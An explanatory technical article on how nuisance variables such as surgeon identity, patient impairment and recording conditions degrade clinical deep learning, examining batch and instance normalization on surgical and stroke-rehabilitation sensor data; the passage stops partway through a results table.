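# How patient condition, recording setup and surgical context degrade deep learning on clinical video and sensor data

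## What an extraneous variable is and how it harms a model

Clinical deep learning applies neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, to recordings made during medical care, such as video from a camera inside the abdomen, signals from motion sensors on a patient's arm, X-rays and photographs of skin. Each training example pairs a recording with a label. For instance, an expert might mark which step of an operation is under way at each moment of a video, or outline an organ. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output agrees with the expert's labels. Each layer turns the recording into features, which are numbers that later layers use to compute the answer. Clinicians then use the network with patients, surgeons, devices and hospitals that supplied none of the training examples.

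An extraneous variable, also called a nuisance variable, is irrelevant to the task but strongly affects the recorded data. For example, the recording of a stitch changes if another surgeon makes it, the lamp is dimmer, or the sensor sits two centimetres further down the wrist. *Be Like Water* (Kaku, Mohan and colleagues, 2020) applied the word "extraneous" to motion data from surgeons and stroke patients. Below, x stands for the recording, y for the label and z for the extraneous variable.

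The terms for how z harms a model are used loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders as names used for a single phenomenon. The same drop in accuracy can also come from quite different causes. Four effects (shift, shortcut, information loss and task difference) should be distinguished, because a remedy for one can be useless against another or make it worse.

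### Shift and shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, write the joint probability of label, nuisance and recording as a product of three factors:

p(y, z, x) = p(y) · p(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

In surgical terms, the first factor is how often each step of the operation occurs, the second is which conditions accompany that step, and the third is what the camera records under those conditions. In both shifts and shortcuts, the third factor stays the same everywhere, and the second causes the problem.

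In a **shift**, z has no connection with y, either in training or in use, so p(z | y) is simply p(z). But the mix of conditions changes: p_train(z) ≠ p_use(z). It follows that p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), and the network meets recordings unlike those it learned from. Machine learning has the name covariate shift for this pattern, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines by a changed p(x) and an unchanged p(y | x), with scanners and acquisition protocols among the usual causes. (The second condition holds exactly only if the recording reveals what z was. If it does not, the best guess at y can move a little too.)

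A network can get worse even when the correct rule for getting from x to y has not changed, because it learned that rule only where it had examples. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that nothing guarantees the network's behaviour on kinds of variation that the training data lacked.

A hypothetical network distinguishes dissecting from suturing by one feature, roughly the redness of the tissue in view. Dissecting frames average 0.6 and suturing frames 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies about 98% of frames correctly. A second hospital's camera makes everything paler, which lowers every value by 0.1. This happens during both steps, so the paleness carries no information about which one is under way. But dissecting frames now average 0.5, so half of them are classified as suturing, and overall accuracy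 falls to about 75%. The two steps are still as separable as before, and moving the threshold to 0.4 would restore the 98% accuracy.

In a **shortcut**, z is associated with y in the training data (p_train(z | y) ≠ p_train(z)), but this association changes or disappears when the model is used (p_use(z | y) ≠ p_train(z | y)). Only this effect makes z a spurious correlate in the strict sense, because in a shift z and y are not correlated.

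Suppose one surgeon, who always stands on the same side of the table, made all the training videos for the same two steps. Of the 10,000 frames, half show dissecting and half show suturing. A grasper is in the left half of the picture in 90% of dissecting frames and in the right half in 90% of suturing frames. A network that uses only the grasper's side gets 9,000 frames right. If the developers set aside 2,000 frames at random for testing, the network also scores about 90% on those, as it would on any other random split, because the link between side and step is the same. It would score 50%, no better than guessing, at a hospital where the grasper's side is unrelated to the step, and 10% at one where the surgeon habitually stands on the opposite side. Puli and colleagues prove a general version of that last case for a small family of bell-curve distributions. When a nuisance that rises with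 the label in training falls with it in use, the trained predictor does worse than one that ignores the recording.

Even a perfect learner would do the same. Suppose the tissue in these videos indicates the right step in 85% of frames, and that its errors are independent of the grasper's. The grasper's side gives odds of 9 to 1, and the tissue gives 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. When the two disagree, the grasper is the stronger evidence, so the most accurate rule for the training data follows the grasper in every frame. The best rule would follow the tissue instead only if the tissue were right more than 90% of the time.

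Networks can rely on an easy false cue even when the proper evidence is perfect. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) trained networks on synthetic data with adjustable difficulty of the true rule and share of training points that broke the false link. With well-separated clusters and a simple true rule, the link hardly harmed plain training until about 99% of the points came from the setting with the link. With a more tangled but still perfect rule, a network of fixed size relied more on the false cue as the rule grew harder. A 90% link in the data is therefore not enough alone to predict what a network will do. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used several datasets, including one that closely resembles the grasper example. The task is to tell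 moons from stars, and the false cue is the quadrant of the picture containing the object, which contradicts the label in 10% of training images and 50% of test images. Across the paper's datasets, a larger learning rate (bigger steps when adjusting the weights) tended to give networks that performed better once the link was gone.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a spurious correlation can exist in the data without the network using it, and that recovering the scanner or hospital from a network's features does not show that its answers depend on them. Testing for that dependence requires changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content the same, then checking whether the answers change.

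A network can exploit an extraneous variable only if it can detect it in the data, and how easily it can do so varies widely. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to recognise patients' sex from medical images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.98 or better on chest X-rays but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina. They then mislabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the result. Accuracy dropped significantly only in datasets where group membership was easy to detect. In the others, the network had to treat both groups alike, so the correct labels in one group largely offset the errors in the other.

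### Information loss and task difference

In **information loss**, z removes evidence about y. In the redness example, this happens when smoke from a cautery tool, which seals vessels with heat, fills the view and pulls both steps towards the same grey. Dissecting frames now average 0.52 and suturing frames 0.48, with the same spread as before, so the best possible dividing line gets only about 66% of frames right. Retraining on smoky video will not improve on that if the model still uses only redness. Training and testing within the difficult condition helps distinguish information loss from a shift. If the score recovers, the original problem was a shift. If it stays low despite plenty of examples, the evidence has probably gone, though a weak network or poor labels could produce the same result.

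*No Fair Lunch* (2023) applies similar reasoning to groups of patients. A disease may be harder to predict in some groups than in others, so a lower score for one group is not, on its own, a meaningful sign of a biased algorithm. Lost information can also make a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. When Sreekumar and Boddeti let their clusters overlap, so that no rule based on the proper evidence could be perfect, larger networks were more prone to the false cue than smaller ones, especially when few training points contradicted it. On the tangled but solvable task, larger networks were more robust.

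A **task difference** is a real difference in the work or the labels between sites, so z is more than a nuisance. Suppose the second hospital counts the final sealing of small vessels as suturing while the first counts it as dissecting, and that this affects 10% of frames. A network that reproduces the first hospital's labels perfectly will score 90% at the second, and colour correction will not help. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, in which p(y | x) changes, and they see no clear solution without knowing how the labelling differs. Someone may have to relabel part of the data. In one example from Jones and Glocker, a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports, and label quality varies with the report's language. In another, clinics refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease, so the disease looks different from clinic to clinic.

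The proportions of the labels, p(y), can also differ, for example when one hospital sees more of a disease than another. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a change in image characteristics and a change in disease prevalence can alter the network's outputs in much the same way, which makes it hard to choose a remedy. Recalibrating the outputs corrects for a change in prevalence if nothing else has changed, whereas methods that correct for a change of scanner fail when prevalence changes.

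Removing z from the features does not always help either. Jones and Glocker prove that if test data follow the same distribution as training data, a method cannot remove group information that the network would otherwise have used without also losing information relevant to the label. Removal helps only when the link between z and the label will not hold in the test data. Nuisance and clinical information also cannot always be separated, so *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a network to ignore a variable may suppress a legitimate clinical difference along with the shortcut, or instead of it.

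Augmentation is a common precaution that randomly alters training examples so that a network stops depending on the altered property. Mirroring a random half of the grasper frames left to right would break the link between the grasper's side of the frame and the surgical step, but randomly changing their brightness would not.

### Held-out and external tests

Developers typically divide their labelled data into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress during training, and a test set that they use only at the end. A held-out test uses this test set, which comes from the same collection as the training data. Cross-validation is a variant that makes fuller use of the data. *Radiological images and machine learning* (2019) describes it as splitting the data at random into several parts and holding out each part once while training on the rest. An external test uses data from a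 hospital, device or group of people absent from training. Clinical writers tend to call these tests internal and external validation, as *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* does, but this sense of "validation" is unrelated to the validation set.

Held-out scores also tend to become too optimistic over time. Castro and colleagues note that developers repeatedly reuse the same data to improve a model, and knowledge of the test set leaks into their choices. After deployment, there are usually no labels to check predictions against. External tests can help correct this, but Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe them as often neglected. When researchers do run them, scores mostly fall. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review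 of deep-learning studies in which almost a quarter reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single external test score, however, does not show why a model's performance dropped. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared ordinary external tests with tests on external patients matched to resemble the development data. For several hospitals, the drop came largely from differences in the patient data, and the model remained reliable on patients like those it had learned from. At one hospital, a marked drop remained even after matching, which suggests a less dependable model.

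### Accuracy, recall, area under the ROC curve and Dice score

Most performance measures use four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A network usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as positive.

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right, and it depends heavily on how common each answer is. If bleeding occupies 5% of a video, a network that always answers "no bleeding" has an accuracy of 95%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that correctly identifies 90% of positives and 80% of negatives. The same algorithm has an accuracy of 85% when half the cases are positive and 89% when nine in ten are.

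*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the network finds, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. The always-no network has a recall of 0.

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC; ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic) measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented shift, the paler camera lowers every value equally, so the ranking does not change and the AUROC stays above 0.99 while accuracy falls to 75%. For the network that uses only the grasper's side, the AUROC falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and accuracy falls too.

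This difference appears in real data. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on chest X-rays from one American hospital, fixed its thresholds there and tested it at others. On radiographs from Stanford, recall for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, equivalent to finding one case out of 121. Recall for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. The AUROC for both findings stayed above 0.82, so the network still ranked sick patients above healthy ones reasonably well, but its thresholds no longer suited the data. On radiographs from Hanoi, the average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues connect this with cleaner labels, which a panel of radiologists had agreed on, whereas software had extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports.

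For tasks in which the network outlines a region, such as an organ in a surgical image, the usual measure is the *Dice score*. If A is the region that the expert marked and B the region that the network marked, then

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars count pixels and A ∩ B is the overlap. The score is 0 when the regions do not touch and 1 when they coincide. Say the expert marks 100 pixels, the network marks 80, and 60 of these lie in both regions: the Dice score is 120/180, or 0.67. Reinke and colleagues point out that the same quantity goes by the name F1 score elsewhere; it is the harmonic mean of recall (here 60/100) and precision, the share of the network's marked pixels that are correct (60/80).

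The same number of missed pixels lowers the Dice score more for a small structure than for a large one. A network that misses 10 pixels of a 20-pixel vessel and makes no other errors scores 0.67, but it scores 0.995 if it misses 10 pixels of a 1,000-pixel organ. Reinke and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low score as bad in itself, and recommend comparing it with the disagreement between human annotators on the same images.

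## Surgeon and patient identity in motion-sensor data

Two surgeons who make the same stitch produce different motion data because one moves faster, holds the needle at another angle or pauses more often. Stroke patients differ even more, since one may reach for a cup almost normally while another can barely lift a hand. The extraneous variable z here is the person, and every new surgeon or patient has a value of z that is missing from the training data. Kaku and colleagues measured how much this reduces model performance on one dataset of surgeons and one of stroke patients. They traced part of the drop to batch normalization, a standard component of neural networks, and tested a simple replacement.

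### The recordings

The surgical data come from the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set (JIGSAWS). Eight surgeons of differing skill repeated three exercises on a benchtop model: suturing, tying knots and passing a needle. They used the da Vinci robot, whose instrument arms copy the movements the surgeon makes with two hand controls. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (2026) lists the 19 numbers that the robot logs 30 times a second for each hand control and each of two instrument arms: three for position, nine for orientation, six for linear and angular velocity and one for the angle of the gripper. Each reading therefore has 76 numbers. Annotators marked every moment with one of 15 gestures, such as pushing the needle through the tissue, and the network must identify the gesture from the motion data alone. The long-term aim is to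 help train surgeons, so a network that works only for these eight would be of little use.

StrokeRehab holds recordings of 32 stroke patients performing nine everyday activities five times each, including drinking, combing their hair and brushing their teeth. The dataset has since grown to 51 patients and 20 healthy people, according to *HRTR* (2025). The patients wore inertial measurement units, small sensors that register acceleration and rotation, on the upper body. After processing, the sensor data consist of 78 numbers recorded a hundred times a second. The network has to label each moment as one of five movement types: reaching for an object, transporting it, repositioning the hand near it, stabilizing it, or idling. These labels would make it easier to count a patient's movements. Kaku, Parnandi and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards data-driven stroke rehabilitation via wearable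 sensors and deep learning* that nobody knows how many repetitions a patient needs to recover, because counting them by hand is so slow. In their experience, trained coders need an hour for each minute of video.

The third dataset is a control. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10-C contains its 10,000 test photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. Kaku and colleagues trained on the clean photographs and tested on the damaged ones. Here z is the kind of damage, and nothing else about the pictures changes. They also tested on clean CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, where training and test data come from the same source and no extraneous variable changes.

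The network received the sensor data in windows of 200 consecutive readings, which covered just under seven seconds of surgery or two seconds of a patient's movement. It processed each sensor variable in its own layers, then combined the results and labeled every time step.

### Batch normalization and a new person

A convolutional network computes its features with filters. Each filter is a short pattern of weights that slides along the recording and produces one number per position. Batch normalization keeps these numbers in a steady range, in four steps:

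1. During training the network processes a batch of windows at a time. For each filter, it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the numbers that the filter produced for that batch.
2. It subtracts μ from each number h and divides by σ, so that the filter's output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It multiplies the result by a factor γ and adds an offset β, both of which it learns during training.
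4. It keeps running averages of μ and σ across all batches. After training these averages stay fixed, and the network applies them to every later recording.

The output is therefore

γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

with μ and σ from the current batch in training and from the frozen averages in use. (Real implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

The fourth step assumes that features have the same mean and spread in use as in training. Suppose a filter's output had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across the training patients. For a new patient, who moves in larger and jerkier arcs, the same filter has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 18 is ordinary for this patient, only half a standard deviation above the personal average. Normalizing it with the frozen training statistics gives (18 − 10) / 2 = 4, a value the later layers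 almost never received in training, whereas the patient's own statistics give (18 − 16) / 4 = 0.5. Under the frozen statistics, the patient's normalized features have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, instead of the 0 and 1 that the later layers were trained on.

Kaku and colleagues looked for this pattern in their networks by normalizing the test data with the frozen statistics and computing the mean and standard deviation of each filter's output. For clean CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the means clustered around 0 and the standard deviations around 1, as expected. For the new surgeons, the new patients and the damaged photographs, many filters were far from these values. The researchers then divided each test person's data in two and normalized one half with statistics from the other. This brought the means and standard deviations back to about 0 and 1, though less closely for the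 surgeons than for the patients and the photographs.

### Two ways to adapt the statistics

The remedy is to compute μ and σ from the new data, which automatically does what moving the threshold did in the paler-camera example. There are two main ways to do this.

*Batch-based* adaptive normalization passes a batch of recordings from one person through the network and normalizes with that batch's mean and standard deviation. This requires knowing which recordings belong together. That is reasonable to assume for a surgeon or patient, whose name is on the file, but less so for room lighting.

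*Instance-based* adaptive normalization, usually called instance normalization, computes the statistics separately for each window. Since each window comes from one person, the method requires no identity labels. The estimates are noisier because they come from only a few numbers, so the network also uses per-window statistics during training to avoid a mismatch between training and inference.

Instance normalization came from research on image style transfer. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) credit a 2016 method called AdaBN with recomputing batch statistics on the new domain. Their own method recomputes them for each batch at prediction time. It did very well on artificially damaged images but less well on more natural kinds of shift, and gave mixed results in networks pretrained on another dataset.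 Tests on damaged photographs therefore tend to overstate how well these methods work, and results on clinical datasets deserve more weight.

### What adaptation gained

The table gives the accuracy in per cent for each way of computing the mean and standard deviation.

| Dataset | Frozen statistics | Adaptive, per window or image | Adaptive, per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | 67.2 | 72.7 | 65.5 |
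| StrokeRehab | 48.3 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C (damaged) | 72.6 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (clean) | 94.2 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clean) | 92.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |

Instance normalization improved performance on all three datasets with a changing extraneous variable but lowered it by about two points on the clean images. Kaku and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the mean square instead of the mean and standard deviation, and it gave similar results in most cases.

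Their description of the JIGSAWS result needs two corrections. They write that adaptive schemes outperformed non-adaptive ones by "around 10%", but the table shows a gain of 5.5 points, or about 8% in relative terms. They also describe two incompatible splits of the surgeons. The main text puts eight surgeons in the training set and two others in the validation and test sets, which is impossible with eight surgeons in all. The appendix has six for training, one for validation and one for testing, over six random splits. They almost certainly ran the appendix version, because the results from its six splits average to within a tenth of a point of the figures in the main table.

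With frozen statistics, accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 73.8% across the six splits, a far wider gap than any choice of normalization produced. Instance normalization raised accuracy in all six, by 1.7 to 9.0 points. Batch-based adaptation raised it in two, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. The gain in every split is decent evidence that instance normalization helps with new surgeons, but each split tested only one surgeon, so at least two of the eight were never tested.

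The StrokeRehab gain is much larger, at 15.6 points, but it comes from a single split with 21 patients for training, five for validation and six for testing, and six is few when impairment varies so much. A more careful follow-up by the same group gives reason to doubt the size of that gain. Kaku and colleagues recorded 48 patients, trained on 33 with mild or moderate impairment and tested on eight others like them. They replaced batch normalization with instance normalization in two network designs, each with and without separate initial layers for the different sensor variables. Across the four networks, balanced accuracy (the average recall across the five movement types) rose by 2.3 to 2.7 points. In cross-validation on the training patients, it rose by 1.4 to 3.2 points.

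The gap shrank from 15 points to between two and three because networks with frozen statistics scored about 64% to 67% in the follow-up, compared with 48% before. The follow-up had more training patients, so the frozen statistics reflected a wider range of people. The researchers also centred and scaled the sensor inputs separately for each repetition of each task, which removes much of a patient's personal offset and scale before the first layer. *Be Like Water* centred and scaled its inputs too, but does not specify over what stretch of data. If this explanation is right, plain preprocessing can provide a good part of the original gain.

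Adaptive normalization statistics also did little for patients unlike any in training. For seven severely impaired patients, the instance-normalized network reached 43.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. Architecture mattered about as much as normalization. The group's later system, *PrimSeq* (2021), outputs the sequence of movements directly and outperformed a convolutional network that labelled each moment.

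The largest test of instance normalization on clinical sensor signals is in *PSDNorm* (Gnassounou, Collas and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings of electrical brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) from about 11,000 people in ten sleep datasets. The network assigned each half-minute of the night to one of five stages, from waking to dreaming sleep. It was trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth, rotating through all ten, with instance normalization replacing batch normalization only in the first three layers. Balanced accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.0% averaged over datasets, and from 78.1% to 79.3% averaged over people. The paper's own layer, which also matches how strongly each frequency is present in the signal, added a few tenths of a point more. On the hardest dataset, of children with an average age under seven, instance normalization gained four points when the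 network trained on everyone in the training datasets and lost two when it trained on at most 400 people per dataset. An effect that changes sign like this is hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs, which was large for that dataset.

Adaptation thus seems to help most when the training set is small and uniform and the inputs keep each person's offset and scale. When the training set includes thousands of varied people, frozen statistics already cover most of the variation a new person introduces.

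### Reading a person's identity from the features

One explanation for why adaptive normalization helps is that it removes information about the person from the features, leaving only the movement. To test this, Kaku and colleagues trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict z (the surgeon, patient or type of damage) from the features in the next-to-last layer. The more accurate the decoder, the more information the features contain about z. The table shows the decoders' accuracy in per cent.

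| What the decoder guesses | Raw signal | Frozen statistics | Adaptive, per window or image | Adaptive, per batch | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon (JIGSAWS) | 98.4 | 94.5 | 51.2 | 91.4 | 12.5 |
| Patient (StrokeRehab) | 68.0 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 48.5 | 3.1 |
| Type of damage (CIFAR-10-C) | 78.0 | 50.6 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 5.3 |

The results for surgeons fit the explanation. The decoder could almost always identify the surgeon from the raw motion data, and did nearly as well from the features when statistics were frozen. With instance normalization, its accuracy fell gradually with depth. It was still 80.9% in the layers where the separate sensor variables had just been combined, and 51.2% at the end. That is four times chance, so instance normalization made the features less dependent on the surgeon, but far from independent.

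The StrokeRehab results do not fit the pattern of accuracy rising as identity becomes harder to recognize. Instance normalization raised classification accuracy on these stroke patients by 15.6 points, the largest gain in the study, but the decoder's success at identifying patients barely changed, from 24.6% to 26.0%. Batch-based adaptation raised accuracy by 13.3 points and doubled how often the decoder recognized the patient. Kaku and colleagues treat StrokeRehab as an exception because the features with frozen statistics were poor for everything, including recognizing patients. JIGSAWS is a milder exception, since batch-based adaptation made the surgeon slightly harder to recognize there, yet gesture accuracy fell.

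The test has two limitations. The researchers pooled the features from the training, validation and test sets and split them at random, using 60% to train the decoder, 20% to validate it and 20% to test it. Most of the pooled windows therefore came from people on whom the main network had trained, for whom the frozen statistics were roughly right, so the test provides little evidence about new people in particular. The main network's training windows also overlapped heavily, since each began 25 readings after the last. If the decoder's data kept that overlap, the decoder trained on near-copies of its test windows, which would inflate every figure for surgeons and patients.

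A simpler explanation is still possible. Adaptive normalization matches the mean and standard deviation of the features to what the later layers expect, and that alone can improve accuracy. A person's identity, like the scanner or the hospital, can remain decodable from the features without affecting the model's predictions. Identity may therefore sometimes become harder to decode only as a by-product of correct scaling, and trying to reduce decodability directly could be a mistake.

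### Recordings that are mostly rest

Some of the difference in mean or spread between a new person and the training set is informative, but adaptive normalization treats all of it as a nuisance. The mean of a feature over a recording depends on what the person was doing as well as on how they move in general.

Suppose a filter responds to how strongly the arm is moving. In training, half of its readings come from rest and lie around 8, and half come from reaching and lie around 12, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Together they have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 2, as in the earlier example. With these statistics frozen, rest normalizes to about −1 and reaching to about +1, so the later layers can separate them at 0. Now suppose a new patient's features have not shifted, but the patient sits still for an entire window. That window has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation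 of 0.5. If normalization adapts to the window, a resting reading of 8.5 becomes (8.5 − 8) / 0.5 = 1, the typical value for reaching. Half of the resting readings land above 0, so small tremors at rest appear as reaching.

Larger batches do not solve the problem if one activity takes up most of the person's day. A patient who rests for 90% of a session has a mean reading of 8.4, and about a fifth of the resting readings exceed it.

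A network that uses instance normalization throughout training would not make exactly this mistake, because it has been trained on resting windows in their normalized form. But each normalized layer discards the overall level of each filter's output in the window, and for this filter that level is the best evidence that the arm is at rest. The same loss of information probably explains the two points lost on clean photographs. The follow-up study also hints at this problem, since the instance-normalized network was the most accurate individual model on every movement type except idling. That network also had separate initial layers, so normalization may not be the whole reason. Many of the study's two-second windows contained more than one movement type, which softens the effect, but recordings of a whole day on a ward would contain much longer stretches of pure rest than these exercise sessions.

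The same weakness may explain why batch-based adaptation failed on JIGSAWS. Kaku and colleagues suspect an extraneous variable other than the surgeon. An uneven mix of gestures could also be the cause, though they did not test this. Each of the three exercises uses only some of the fifteen gestures, so a batch with a lot of suturing would have different statistics from one with a lot of knot-tying, even for the same surgeon.

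Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, worked out the general case for EEG. In their model, each person's skull and electrodes mix the brain's signals in a personal way, and recentring the features on that person's own mean cancels the personal scaling. In simplified form, what remains for an example with label y from person j is

b_y − Σ_c π_j(c) · b_c + noise

where b_c is the typical position of class c in feature space and π_j(c) is the share of that class in person j's recording. The classifier needs the first term. The second is the average position of the classes, weighted by how often they occurred. If everyone has the same mix of classes, it is the same constant for everyone and does no harm. If not, it moves each person's features by a different amount, and the recentring has put a new shift in place of the old one.

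Li and colleagues then tested this on real sleep recordings, where the mix of sleep stages varies from person to person. Compared with no adaptation, having the network recentre each person's features lowered balanced accuracy from 66.3% to 64.9% for 394 patients, the group a clinic would use the method on. For 32 healthy sleepers, balanced accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.1%.

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, took a network that classified clean CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.0% accuracy and recomputed its normalization statistics on batches that each contained a single category. Accuracy fell by 75.1 points, although the photographs themselves were unchanged. In the last layers of a well-trained network, each category forms a tight cluster. When every picture in the batch is a cat, the batch mean is the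 centre of the cat cluster, and subtracting it moves all the cats to the middle of the space, where the network no longer recognizes them. Other categories are hardly affected, because their clusters lie in other directions. Recomputing the statistics in early layers does much less damage, because those layers have not yet separated the categories.

### Adapting only part of the way

Most later work on these methods tries to correct for the person while preserving the signal. The simplest compromise, from *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), treats the training statistics as a prior estimate and blends them with those of the test batch. With equal weights, the new patient's mean of 16 would become 13 and the resting window's mean of 8 would become 9, which reduces both errors without eliminating either.

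*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the blend for each recording. It is designed for data that arrive in order, as in activity recognition, where consecutive samples nearly all belong to one class because activities such as sleep can last for hours. The method keeps the frozen mean unless the recording's mean differs from it by more than a tolerance, and then corrects only for the excess. The tolerance is four times the sampling error expected if the recording came from the training distribution. In the running example, with 200 readings per window, the sampling error of the mean is 2/√200, or 0.14, and the tolerance is 0.57. The resting window's mean becomes 8.57 instead of 8. With a similar correction to the standard deviation, about 13% of resting readings end up on the wrong side of 0, instead of half. The new patient's mean becomes 15.43, close to the true 16.

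This is an improvement, but the formula cannot distinguish a patient whose features always run high from one who is lying still, because both produce a window mean far from 10. Gong and colleagues therefore add a small memory of past samples, balanced across the classes the network has predicted, and update the frozen statistics from that memory. On damaged photographs that arrived in correlated order, the combined method had an error rate of 21.1%, 15.1 points lower than the best earlier method. On randomly ordered photographs, it did about as well as the best earlier method, with an error rate of 17.6% against 17.8%.

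Vianna and colleagues treat early and late layers differently. Before deployment, they measure how strongly each filter's statistics depend on the class. In use, they adapt only filters that are insensitive to class, fewer of them in each deeper layer, and freeze the rest. With single-class batches of clean photographs, the loss fell from 75.1 points to 8.0. On the most heavily damaged photographs, the method beat the unadapted network by 3.8 points even with single-class batches.

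They also tested it on detecting fatty liver in ultrasound images, training on data from one hospital and testing on data from another that used a different machine. Fatty livers made up 84% of the training images and 69% of the test images. With that moderate difference, most adaptive methods matched or improved on the unadapted network. When the test batch contained only healthy livers, the selective method still came out ahead. When it contained only fatty livers, the selective method beat the unadapted network only after the researchers added heavy noise to the images. The unadapted network had learned to expect mostly fatty livers, which made it hard to beat on that batch.

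Li and colleagues recentre their sleep recordings and then undo the part of the shift that came from the class mix. They fit one additional correction per person, without labels, choosing the value that makes the network's predictions confident for each half-minute and varied across the night. Balanced accuracy for the patients rose to 69.9%, five points above plain recentring and 3.6 above no adaptation. Favouring varied predictions brings back a weaker assumption about the class mix, which a recording containing only one class would violate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that noise and outliers sometimes make the correction move a person's data the wrong way.

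Li and colleagues fit this correction on a person's entire recording, but a system that gives feedback during a therapy session has only the data recorded so far. In *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the correction to a live stream and tested it on EEG from people imagining movements, a signal that could one day control a rehabilitation device. They deliberately made the two classes unequal, with one to four examples of the rarer class for every ten of the other. Plain recentring scored well below a network that did not adapt, and the gap was about as large at four to ten as at one to ten. The live correction, which uses the latest 32 examples, beat the unadapted network at every ratio but scored below the version that used the whole recording. At the most unequal ratio, it reached about 66% balanced accuracy on one of the two datasets, where guessing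 gives 50%. It was also sensitive to its settings. When it adjusted too slowly, it lagged behind changes in the person's signal, and when it adjusted too fast, it followed the noise in those 32 examples.

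## Stroke severity as a nuisance and as a measurement

Much of the difference that adaptive normalization removes from stroke patients' data is the impairment that therapists want to measure. The standard instrument is the Fugl-Meyer Assessment. A trained assessor watches the patient attempt 33 movements of the arm, wrist and hand, scores each from 0 to 2 and adds the scores, so a healthy person gets 66. Researchers generally call totals of 53 to 65 mild impairment, 26 to 52 moderate and 25 or below severe. The assessment takes 30 to 45 minutes in person, so therapists cannot repeat it often.

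### Accuracy by level of impairment

In their 2020 follow-up study, Kaku and colleagues found that all six methods had balanced accuracy 20 to 26 points lower on severely impaired patients, a group absent from training, than on the milder test patients. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, fell from 53.0% to 33.0%. The best system, which averaged the outputs of two neural networks, fell from 70.1% to 44.4%. Replacing the worst method with the best gained 17 points for the milder group but only 11 for the severe one. They concluded that their approach does not generalize safely to severely impaired patients.

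That drop probably has more than one cause. The severely impaired patients moved differently, which is a shift in the data, but they also performed activities modified to suit what they could manage, which is closer to a difference in task.

In 2022 Kaku, Liu and colleagues, in *StrokeRehab*, published the full dataset and compared training groups directly. The recordings last 43 hours and contain 120,891 labelled movements, which took about 2,700 hours of human work to label. The researchers judged each network by the order of the movements it output, regardless of exact start and end times. Their main measure is the action error rate:

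AER = L(G, P) / length(G)

Here G is the expert's sequence, P is the network's, and L is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the expert marked reach, transport, reposition, idle and the network output reach, transport, stabilize, reposition, it takes two edits to match them (remove "stabilize" and add "idle"), so the rate is 2/4 = 0.5. The rate can exceed 1 if the network outputs many movements that never happened. The human annotators' rate, measured against an expert's labels, was only 0.021.

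The table gives the error rates on sensor data for networks with different training groups. No test person appeared in training.

| Training group | Tested on 4 healthy people | Tested on 8 patients, mild or moderate | Tested on 8 patients, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 healthy people | 0.281 | 0.405 | 0.819 |
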